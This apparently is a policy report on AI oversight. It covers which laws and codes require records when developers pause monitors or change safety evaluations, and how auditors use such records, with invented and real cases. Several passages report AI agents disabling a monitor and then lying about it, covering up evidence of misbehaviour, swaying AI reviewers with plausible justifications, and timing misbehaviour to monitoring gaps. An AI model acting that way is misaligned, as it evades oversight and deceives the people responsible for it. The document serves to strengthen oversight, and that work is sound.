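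The technical documentation is more useful than the logs to a reviewer of oversight changes. It must describe relevant changes to the system over its lifecycle and include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. If the provider permanently removed a monitor built into the hiring tool, the documentation should show it. A six-hour pause in monitoring probably wouldn't appear, because it doesn't change the product's design.

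These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, they would probably not cover the 500 coding agents in the invented six-hour pause, since writing software isn't on the list. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market.

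Two draft standards would spell out Article 12 in more detail. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common requirements for "logging of events in AI systems" (StandICT.eu, *Artificial intelligence*). The European one, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1, 2026), went out for comment in May 2026. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported on 5 June that the international standard had reached its final draft, but neither standard was finished. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the international standard.

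The drafts seem unlikely to fill the gap. VDE, a German engineering association, says the European draft distinguishes changes inside an AI system, such as in its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as in its users or environment. Changes to safeguards aren't among the topics VDE lists. However, the draft has developers use risk management to decide which events to log, so a developer could choose to log when a monitor is stopped.

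### The EU code of practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. These rules matter more to the largest AI developers and already apply. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must evaluate it, document adversarial testing, reduce the risks, and track and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

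Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool and lists the companies that have signed it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. Developers that don't sign must show that they comply in other ways, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

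The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could start enforcing them a year later by requesting information or access to a model, or by recalling one. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

The safety chapter, whose English text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to few companies. Its chairs assumed it would cover 5 to 15. Recital (j) gives a reason to keep change records. It says the information leading up to a serious incident is often "dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the developer notices the incident. Developers therefore need processes for recording this information beforehand rather than relying on documenting it afterwards.

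A signatory must write a Framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risk, and a Model Report for each model it puts on the market. The chapter requires reasons in three situations:

- When a signatory updates its Framework, Measure 1.3 requires a changelog that describes how and why, with a version number and a date.
- When it updates a Model Report, Measure 7.6 requires the same.
- When it assesses its Framework, at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, Measure 1.3 requires it to consider "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence" since the last assessment.

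The third comes closest to requiring a change record for a pause. If the invented company's Framework promised to monitor all its internal agents at all times, the pause on 14 April would count as non-adherence, and the company would have to give a reason. But it could wait until the next assessment, which might be almost a year away, so it wouldn't have to record the reason at the time of the pause.

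The duty also depends on what the company promised. If the Framework said only that the company monitors its agents "as appropriate", the same pause might not count as non-adherence. A developer that makes vague promises has less to explain than one that makes precise ones. METR (2025) has drafted a model framework for signatories, in which a developer weighs how effective its mitigations are against the measured risk before deciding to proceed. A developer could make its version more precise by stating how long a monitor may be off before someone must repeat that comparison.

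For evaluations, a Model Report must describe the tests and tasks, the scoring, and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a developer dropped 198 tasks from ExploitGym between two reports, a careful reader could spot the change, and the changelog should explain why the report changed. The chapter doesn't require a separate entry when the developer makes the change, which could be months before the next report. A signatory must normally send an updated report every six months for its most capable models on the market.

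The chapter also covers unintended losses of monitoring. It lists a model's chain of thought becoming harder for people to read as an example of information that belongs in a Model Report. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so a developer in OpenAI's position would have good reason to report the change.

The requirements are much stricter after a serious incident. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the signatory must send a first report covering the chain of events within five days of learning that its model was involved. The final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident and must include a root cause analysis with "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". This would normally include a monitor that was off at the time. If the signatory still lacks some of the required information, it must disclose that in the report, which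 makes a missing change record visible.

Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep this information for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. The requirement covers only what signatories gather about serious incidents. A record of a pause that seemed harmless would be covered only after someone connected the pause with such an incident, and routine deletion might have removed the record by then.

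### Compiling key decisions on request

Measure 10.1 contains two documentation duties. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of each model, its evaluations and its safety mitigations up to date, and retain this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, but they don't have to collect this information in one place and "may compile it upon the AI Office's request". The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

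The clause sensibly saves developers the time of copying the many decisions they make in tickets, code reviews and meetings into a file that the regulator may never ask for. Signatories must still keep the information, but it can stay where it is until somebody asks for it. For example, security manager B's approval can be in one system and the upgrade's test results in another.

Scattered records disappear at different times. Suppose the AI Office asks in March 2028 about the pause of April 2026. The ticket with B's approval still exists, but Engineer D objected in a chat channel that deletes messages after 90 days, and the company deleted the agents' activity logs after six months. The company would compile an accurate file that showed an approved pause and no dissent, and the AI Office would have no way of knowing that D had objected.

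The ten-year period may not apply to records of key decisions. It comes before the paragraph on those decisions and refers to "documentation", so a signatory could argue that it covers only the detailed descriptions. The AI Office could reply that a company can't provide records on request if it has already discarded them. That is a good argument for keeping the records, but it doesn't establish for how long.

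The chapter also doesn't define a "key" decision. A company that makes 100 oversight changes a month will make 2,400 in two years, most of them trivial. If it selects the key ones only after a request, it will already know what the AI Office is interested in. Even an honest employee might leave out a change to an alarm threshold that seemed minor but turned out to matter.

On a strict reading of the clause, "compile" means gathering records that already exist, so a new explanation from B in 2028 wouldn't be enough. Another recital supports this reading by directing signatories to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. So does recital (j), under which information about incidents can't be documented only in retrospect. The argument isn't conclusive, because recital (j) concerns serious incidents and Measure 10.1 covers documentation in general.

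A developer can avoid the problem with little work by writing a short index entry whenever it makes an oversight change, with the date, the decision, and links to the request, the approval and any objections. The entry would also exempt the linked records from routine deletion. If a witness had signed the index as it grew, the AI Office could check that nobody had added or removed entries after the request. The clause would then save the developer only the work of assembling a file.

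### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

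This duty would cover the monitoring of 500 internal coding agents if they ran on such a model. It requires the company to describe its approach and keep to it, but doesn't require a log of when the monitor was running. As with the EU code, the legal effect of pausing the monitor depends on how the framework is worded. If the company had promised uninterrupted monitoring, the pause would break that promise, and a materially false claim to have kept it could break the law.

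When a large developer materially changes its framework, California requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If it redacts a published document, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. California sets no general retention period for records of everyday oversight.

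The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count.

It is unclear whether this would cover the October case in which one of OpenAI's agents removed a monitor and then falsely denied it. Because the denial came after the removal, lawyers could disagree about whether the agent used deception to subvert the monitoring. They could also disagree about the increase in catastrophic risk. If an engineer had secretly removed the same monitor, this part of the definition wouldn't apply, because it covers only what a model does.

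New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original version on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendment substantially overhauled the Act and brought it close to California's law in many respects. The limits of California's duties on internal use are therefore likely to apply in New York too.

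New York gives developers much less time to report an incident. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version keeps a 72-hour deadline. Three days leaves a developer little time to reconstruct who switched off what, so existing change records would help more than they would under a 15-day deadline.

The December version required large developers to record the specific tests they used and the results, in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Such records would have been very useful for reviewing evaluations. A developer that shortened a test would have needed to keep the task list and grader for both versions, although the duty didn't expressly cover the reason for the change.

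This duty probably did not survive the amendment, bill S8828. California's law, the model for much of the new wording, has no such requirement. The amendment also seems to have dropped related provisions. Kilpatrick Townsend's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists documentation and audit duties in the December version of the Act, while MultiState reports that the final version omits third-party audits. The December text is therefore not a reliable guide for developers or reviewers.

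New York could still require change records without passing another law. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) explains that the amended Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make rules. According to Davis Polk, a new office within the department can also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting. This could give voluntary federal guidance some legal force.

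### American and British guidance

The most relevant federal guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which NIST published with the National Security Agency and CISA in October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" here means AI. ExecutiveGov explains that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead.

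The voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover several stages of an oversight change. Before a run starts, senior leaders should find its risks acceptable, and agents should have no way to interfere with monitors or logs. Developers should also have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. With such a policy, the invented company would have decided in advance whether its 500 agents stop when their monitor goes down.

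After an incident, developers should have tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that are detailed enough to reconstruct what the agents did. Before restarting the agents, they should check that monitors, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work. National Law Review adds that they should confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If the incident happened during training, the recovery also shouldn't teach the model to hide similar behaviour.

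These are good practices for restoring monitoring, but developers have to document their decision to resume, and the risk they accept, only after an incident. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Many oversight changes fall outside that definition:

| Event | Is it a control incident? |
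|---|---|
| An agent removes a monitor that is in its way | Yes, if the action is significant and nobody instructed it |
| An agent removes a monitor because an attacker's hidden text told it to | No, because an attacker's instructions also count as instructions |
| An engineer pauses a monitor without approval | No, because the agent did nothing |
| A full disk stops the activity log | No, though the company's policy may require a shutdown |

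A developer that recorded only control incidents would therefore miss most planned pauses, faults and human mistakes. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. An engineer's unapproved pause might count as one if agents had been probing the monitor's limits at the time, but a routine upgrade wouldn't.

The practices call for preserving as much evidence as an investigation needs, which is hard to judge before anyone knows about the incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, gives examples of how long it can take for an incident to be detected, disclosed or confirmed. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach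 after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach from May.

Deleting logs after 60 days would have destroyed the evidence in all three cases. The AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems would have preserved it, though in Google's case leaving only about two months to find and copy the relevant logs.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its incident-response guidance and examine how logging should change for AI. That work could lead NIST to add material on model lifecycle events and forensic evidence to its log-management guide. A standard event type for pausing or restoring a monitor would fit well in that material.

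Britain's guidance is also voluntary, but one provision comes closer to calling for a change record than anything in the American practices. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025 as a basis for an international standard, asks developers to keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other model configuration that affect how a system works. The log would cover an edit to a prompt telling an agent never to disable its monitor, but it might not cover a new alarm threshold in the monitor itself, since that isn't part of the model's configuration. The provision also doesn't expressly ask developers to record the reason for a change.

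### Whether the law should require change records

Proposals for new rules have concentrated on reporting incidents. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI's planned company policy comes closer to requiring an audit trail of changes, because it would require a documented case that monitoring is adequate for each category of work. But that document would explain why the work could start, and the company would still need a separate record if someone later paused the monitor.

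One argument for a specific duty to keep change records is that existing reporting duties depend on records nobody has to create. The EU code requires signatories to explain how mitigations failed before a serious incident, and New York will require a report within 72 hours. A developer without change records can comply only by asking people what they remember. If it reports honestly that it doesn't know why a monitor was off, the regulator learns little.

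Requiring every large developer to keep such records would also reduce the legal disadvantage of being candid, because a missing record would look worse than an honest one. Keeping them would not take much work if software filled in most of the fields.

However, a badly designed duty to record pauses could discourage monitoring. Each monitor a company runs would add paperwork and potential violations, so managers might install fewer monitors or put off upgrades that would require a pause. The EU code and California's law already create a similar incentive by tying a developer's obligations to its own promises.

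It would also be difficult to define which changes must be recorded. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found broad support in the research literature for reporting AI incidents, but no consensus by July 2025 on what an incident is. "Oversight change" may be harder to define. Stopping a monitor clearly qualifies, but a new training penalty that makes a model's reasoning less informative might look like ordinary research. A narrow definition would miss the side effects that are hardest to notice, while a broad one would cover thousands of trivial changes, and staff might then treat the forms as the Saudi hospital staff treated theirs.

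The duty would also be hard to enforce, because a regulator can't find a pause in the developer's own records if the developer left it out. The burden would then fall most heavily on companies that report honestly, unless the duty also required independent evidence such as heartbeats or outside witnesses.

A limited duty could meet most of these objections. Only the largest developers would have to keep records, and they would record any period longer than a set time in which their agents ran unmonitored, whatever the cause. An agent that never had a monitor would count as unmonitored from the start, so developers couldn't reduce their paperwork by installing fewer monitors. They would also have to record changes to a safety evaluation if they relied on its results to decide on release or internal use.

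The developer would keep these records for at least five years and show them to the regulator on request, while a witness held their fingerprints. Under recital (j), reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the law could also adopt this principle for change records. This would make candour somewhat safer, though it wouldn't stop every lawsuit.

Such a duty seems worth the burden, mainly because it would prevent careless omissions. It would do less against a company determined to hide a pause. It may not need new legislation. New York's Department of Financial Services could try to impose it through its rulemaking powers, and the EU could add it to its code. The chairs of the code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. A two-year interval would put the first review in mid-2027.

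### The rules compared

| Instrument | Whom it binds | From when | What must be recorded | For how long | Must a pause or evaluation change be recorded with a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The system's own events | At least six months | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk systems | The same dates | Technical documentation, including relevant changes and signed test reports | Ten years after the system goes on the market | Lasting changes to the product should appear; short pauses probably won't |
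| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Developers that sign it | Published 10 July 2025; the legal duties behind it began on 2 August 2025 | Frameworks, Model Reports, evaluations, serious incidents and key decisions | Five years for incidents; ten for descriptions of evaluations and mitigations; unclear for key decisions | Indirectly, through reasons for non-adherence and for updated reports |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | Framework, summaries of internal-use risk and critical safety incidents | Five years for redacted information | Only for material changes to the framework |
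| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers with models developed, deployed or operating in the state | 1 January 2027 | Framework and safety incidents; the December 2025 duty to keep test records probably lapsed | Deployment plus five years for test records in the December version | Probably only for changes to the framework, as in California |
| NIST, NSA and CISA key practices | Nobody; voluntary | 16 October 2026 | Tamper-resistant logs, the decision to resume and the remaining risk | As long as an investigation needs them | Only the decision to resume after an incident |
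| UK code on AI cyber security | Nobody; voluntary | 31 January 2025 | Changes to system prompts and model configuration | No fixed period | Some changes, but no express need for a reason |
| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | Nobody; both were drafts in June 2026 | Not yet in force | Events in AI systems | Not settled | Not among the topics that VDE lists for the European draft |

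## Using the records to review past oversight decisions

Suppose the company kept the full record of its six-hour pause on 14 April, although no law specifically required it to. When it learns of the deleted research archive in June, it asks J, an internal auditor, whether the pause was to blame. Both the pause and the review below are invented.

### Fixing the question and building the timeline

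J first splits the question into parts that can be answered from records. Would the monitor have detected the deletion if it had been running? Was security manager B right to approve the pause on 13 April? Why did nobody notice the deletion until June?

J also has to choose a period to review. The outside review of the Hugging Face incident covered one week, which left out the warnings of May and June. J therefore starts with engineer A's request on 10 April and ends with the discovery. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR thinks such an inquiry should establish, including the models involved, the conditions, the safeguards that were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. An activity log can help with most of these, but J needs the change records to see which safeguards were active.

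Before relying on those records, J compares the trail with the witness's latest signed fingerprint, and they match. If they hadn't matched, J would have had to work from other sources and open a separate inquiry into the alteration.

J then puts the events in order:

| Corrected time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | A requests the pause | Request system |
| 13 April, 16:20 | B approves it | Change record |
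| 14 April, 09:00 | Version 4.2 of the monitor stops | Change record and last heartbeat |
| 14 April, 09:03 | Agent 317 removes the archive's deletion lock | File server log |
| 14 April, 11:20 | Agent 317 deletes the archive | Activity log |
| 14 April, 15:00 | Version 4.3 starts | Change record and first heartbeat |
| 15 April, 11:48 | Version 4.3 reports that it has finished reading the saved logs | Monitor log |
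| 15 April, 12:00 | B closes the change | Change record |

The file server's log gave 08:58 for the removal of the lock, two minutes before the monitor stopped. J compared the server's clock with the others and found that it was five minutes slow. Without this correction, J would have blamed version 4.2 for missing a removal that happened after it had stopped.

### Examining what happened in the gap

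Next, J matches the agents' actions to the change records. An action at time t falls within a pause if the record covers that agent and

start ≤ t < end

At their May rate, the agents would make about 41,000 tool calls in six hours. Software can match these calls to the change record in seconds if the change record and the activity log use the same identifiers. If the change record lists agents by team and the activity log lists them by session number, J has to work out by hand which sessions belong to which team.

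The problem is worse when the records are split between two organisations. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a health system whose doctors use a vendor's AI assistant to draft notes. The health system later finds that patients' follow-up care was delayed. To learn which version of the assistant the doctors were using, reviewers would need records from both the vendor and the health system.

J now measures coverage. The change record correctly states that no monitor read the agents' actions live for 3,000 agent-hours. It also states that version 4.3 would read the saved logs by noon the next day, but J finds that it read the logs of only 470 agents. The logs of the other 30, including agent 317, reached storage that evening, after version 4.3 had read every file it could find and reported that it had finished. Those logs cover 180 agent-hours that nothing had ever examined.

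The company still has the transcripts because the change record exempted them from routine deletion. J reads agent 317's transcript and learns that an engineer had asked the agent to free up space on a full test server, and that the agent mistook the archive for old test output.

J then runs version 4.2 on the same transcript, and it raises no alert. The agent had used the new type of tool call that prompted the upgrade because version 4.2 couldn't read it. The pause therefore probably made no difference to the deletion. The incomplete check of the saved logs mattered more, because the company keeps backups of its test servers for only 30 days. An alert on 15 April would have allowed it to restore the archive, but by June the backup was gone.

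### When there is too much to read

One person can read 30 transcripts, but the Hugging Face incident involved around 1,200 agents. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They called a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They did not notice the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have detected it.

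They had more trouble with gullibility than with lying. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, reports that Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist and one of the three, said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the AI analysis. This matters for reviews of oversight changes because an agent that has switched off a monitor will often have written a plausible justification in the transcript. A reviewer could reduce the problem by first showing the model only the agent's actions and asking what they did, then adding the agent's explanation.

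People should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the model has cleared. If they read 300 and find no violations, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleared transcripts contain one, because at a rate of 1% or higher, a sample that size would include a violation at least 95% of the time. This assumes that the readers would recognise any violation in the sample.

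### Judging the decision on what was known

J already knows about the deletion, so hindsight may bias J's opinion of B's approval. Because warnings about hindsight do little to reduce that bias, J asks a colleague, K, to decide the request again. K receives the file as it stood at 16:20 on 13 April, including engineer D's objection, in a batch with nine other old requests. K doesn't know that any of them led to trouble.

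K approves the pause but asks why the company couldn't also block deletions on test systems for six hours. That would have had little downside and would have addressed D's objection. J concludes that the approval was reasonable but that B overlooked this precaution. One colleague's view is weak evidence, so J would ask several colleagues about a more serious case.

J is more critical of how B closed the change. B knew the check was supposed to cover 500 agents but accepted a message that gave no number. This would have been a mistake even if the archive had survived.

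### Looking for patterns

A single record can't show whether B was careless or whether everyone closes changes this way. J looks at the past year and finds 19 changes that depended on someone reading saved logs later. In seven of them, closed by four different managers, the final entry had no count. J recommends changing the form so that nobody can close such a change until the number of agents checked equals the number covered.

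The same search can find waivers that someone keeps renewing, pauses that cluster before release dates, and emergency access that has become routine. Some patterns are ambiguous. If B approved all 60 requests in a year, the requests may all have been good, or B may not have read them. To find out, J could check how long B had each file open, or repeat K's exercise with a sample that includes some bad requests.

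Software can check rules about the order of events. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, do this with linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. The rule that every pause must eventually end in a restoration looks like this:

□(pause → ◇restore)

The square means "always" and the diamond means "eventually". A reviewer can never find a violation of this rule, because somebody could still restore the monitor tomorrow, however long it has been off. Until then, the pause counts only as "not violated or satisfied yet". The rule needs a deadline, such as restoration within eight hours.

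In this method, a language model labels the events and ordinary logic checks their order. Small models used this way matched or beat much stronger models that judged the logs without the logic checks. The accuracy of the models judging alone fell as related events lay further apart and as the number of rules grew. The experiments concerned the behaviour of AI systems, not changes to oversight, but oversight records can also contain related events that lie far apart, such as a waiver granted in January and still active in June. If the change records have fixed event types, the company doesn't need a model to label the events.

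### Who can review what

J had an unusually easy time, because an internal auditor could read everything. Other reviewers have more independence and less access:

| Reviewer | What they can usually see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Potentially all records, systems and staff | The company employs or hires them, and their findings go to the board |
| Outside evaluators | What their agreement with the company allows | The company usually chooses them and may redact their reports |
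| Regulators | What the law lets them demand | They have to know what to ask for |
| Courts | Documents and witnesses relevant to a dispute | They usually become involved years later, and legal advice is normally off limits |

Gomez and colleagues divide what an internal auditor might see into four kinds of information. Applied to the pause, they would provide different evidence:

| Kind of information | Examples | What it could show about the pause |
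|---|---|---|
| Structural | Safety policies, organisation charts | B had authority to approve pauses of up to eight hours |
| Procedural | Internal reports, control designs | The company had a procedure for closing a change |
| Operational | Staff interviews, incident records | B had accepted the word "finished" without a count |
| Technical | Logs, monitoring systems, code | Version 4.3 had missed 30 agents |

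An auditor who saw only structural and procedural information would have concluded that the company had a sensible rule, without discovering that the rule had failed. Technical access carries the greatest security risk. Gomez and colleagues suggest managing that risk with tiers of access, a "clean room" where auditors can examine material, and limits on how long and how fast they can read.

The same paper compares audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Model audits go out of date fastest, cost the most and delay releases the most. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as monitoring and logging, stay valid for longer because those controls change more slowly. Governance audits, which cover who may approve or override each decision, are the cheapest and last longest. An occasional audit of the approval procedure would therefore be a sensible start for a company that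 can't afford more, but it would have to cover the monitoring system too to find a fault like the one in version 4.3's check.

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues reported little evidence that anyone was auditing AI developers' overall governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Outside access has since grown. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, an October 2026 Reuters story published by CNA, six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

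Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information remain off limits to METR. The exclusion of privileged information is another reason not to send change records through a lawyer. If a monitor of customers' agents failed, METR could see the change record but, without customer data, perhaps not what the agents did while the monitor wasn't working.

Outside evaluators can also test a monitor. METR's *Updates* page reports that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Such a test can reveal weaknesses that are missing from the change records because nobody knew about them.

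### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its best-known review at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was accelerating the company's own research. The review did not concern a paused monitor, but it shows what happens when outsiders see far more than they may publish. METR's evidence included test scores for unreleased models, computing data, internal surveys and about 15 staff interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

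METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions more fully in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check,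 but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

Readers could still check some things:

- METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know which conclusions depend on hidden material.
- It reported that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.
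- They could repeat the calculation for released models. However, Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could support the view that there was one jump and otherwise no change of pace.

So readers can't confirm the central conclusion themselves and have to trust METR's judgement. That is reasonable up to a point because METR doesn't accept payment for this work, although AI companies do give it access to their models. METR also disclosed its uncertainty. Some people claimed in staff polls to work up to 12 times faster, and METR described those polls as very weak evidence.

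METR used its access to compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one and other internal data, which no outsider could have done. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

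Anthropic's reason for redacting would rarely justify hiding a change record. A competitor can't build a better model from the fact that a monitor was off for six hours, that a manager approved it, or that 30 agents' logs went unread. A company could publish those facts and withhold the monitor's alarm thresholds, because they would help someone evade the monitor. For anything it withholds, METR's table is a good example to follow.

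### The Uber crash

Two older investigations show what reviewers with legal powers can and can't recover. On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

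The board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait one second before responding to such an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. Video and phone records showed that the operator had been looking at a phone.

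The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's modifications disabled this whenever the computer was driving. Uber told investigators that its radar and Volvo's might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. These are plausible technical reasons, like the reason for pausing version 4.2. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. This indicates how much protection Uber had given up, although Volvo had an interest in the result.

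About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator became the main substitute for the disabled automatic braking. A camera recorded the operators, but the board found that managers rarely looked at the footage. The board blamed the crash mainly on the operator's distraction and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

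The vehicle logs could not show whether anyone at Uber had considered the two changes together, so investigators had to rely on company documents and on what staff told them after a death, when memories and incentives had changed. A change record for the brakes would have listed the operators as the compensating measure, and anyone who later asked to remove one operator would have had to refer to that record.

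### The Horizon judgment

The British case had the opposite problem, because the log identified people but didn't record what they did. The Post Office kept its branches' accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the people who ran the branches responsible and prosecuted hundreds of them. For years it denied that anybody could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the branch knowing.

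In *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)* (2019), the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely and had done so. In the older version of Horizon, they could insert transactions that appeared to come from the branch's own counter. The judge, Peter Fraser, established this from witnesses, experts and support tickets that described particular interventions.

The court couldn't reconstruct a complete list of the alterations. Fujitsu's logs of its most privileged users went back only to 2009, and until July 2015 they recorded when those users logged on and off but not what they did while connected. If a branch had an unexplained shortfall one night in 2012, the log might show that a Fujitsu engineer was connected that night, but not whether the engineer had altered the branch's account.

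An AI developer could easily have the same kind of log. If an entry shows only that an administrator spent 40 minutes on the monitoring server, the administrator may have carried out a routine inspection, changed a threshold or stopped a monitor. The developer needs to record the commands, or at least the settings before and after each session.

Horizon also shows that missing records can harm the people who get blamed. The branches had no access to Fujitsu's logs, and English courts presume that a computer was working properly without evidence to the contrary. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, many years after some of those convicted had gone to prison. If an AI developer's audit trail can't show whether an agent or an engineer switched off a monitor, the company shouldn't be allowed to presume it was the engineer.

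### Privacy, secrets and deletion

Giving reviewers access to the records creates risks for others whose information they contain. Change records contain little personal data beyond the names of staff, but the activity logs linked to them can contain customers' messages, private code and passwords. A company should store the two separately, so that a reviewer who needs only the dates of pauses doesn't have to open the logs.

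Some of the details are also useful to attackers, including AI agents. An agent that can read when monitoring will be paused next week could wait until then to misbehave. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because these systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Agents shouldn't have access to the trail except to submit entries through a separate program.

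Reviewers can leak information too. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels, and only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, which they discuss by codename. Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

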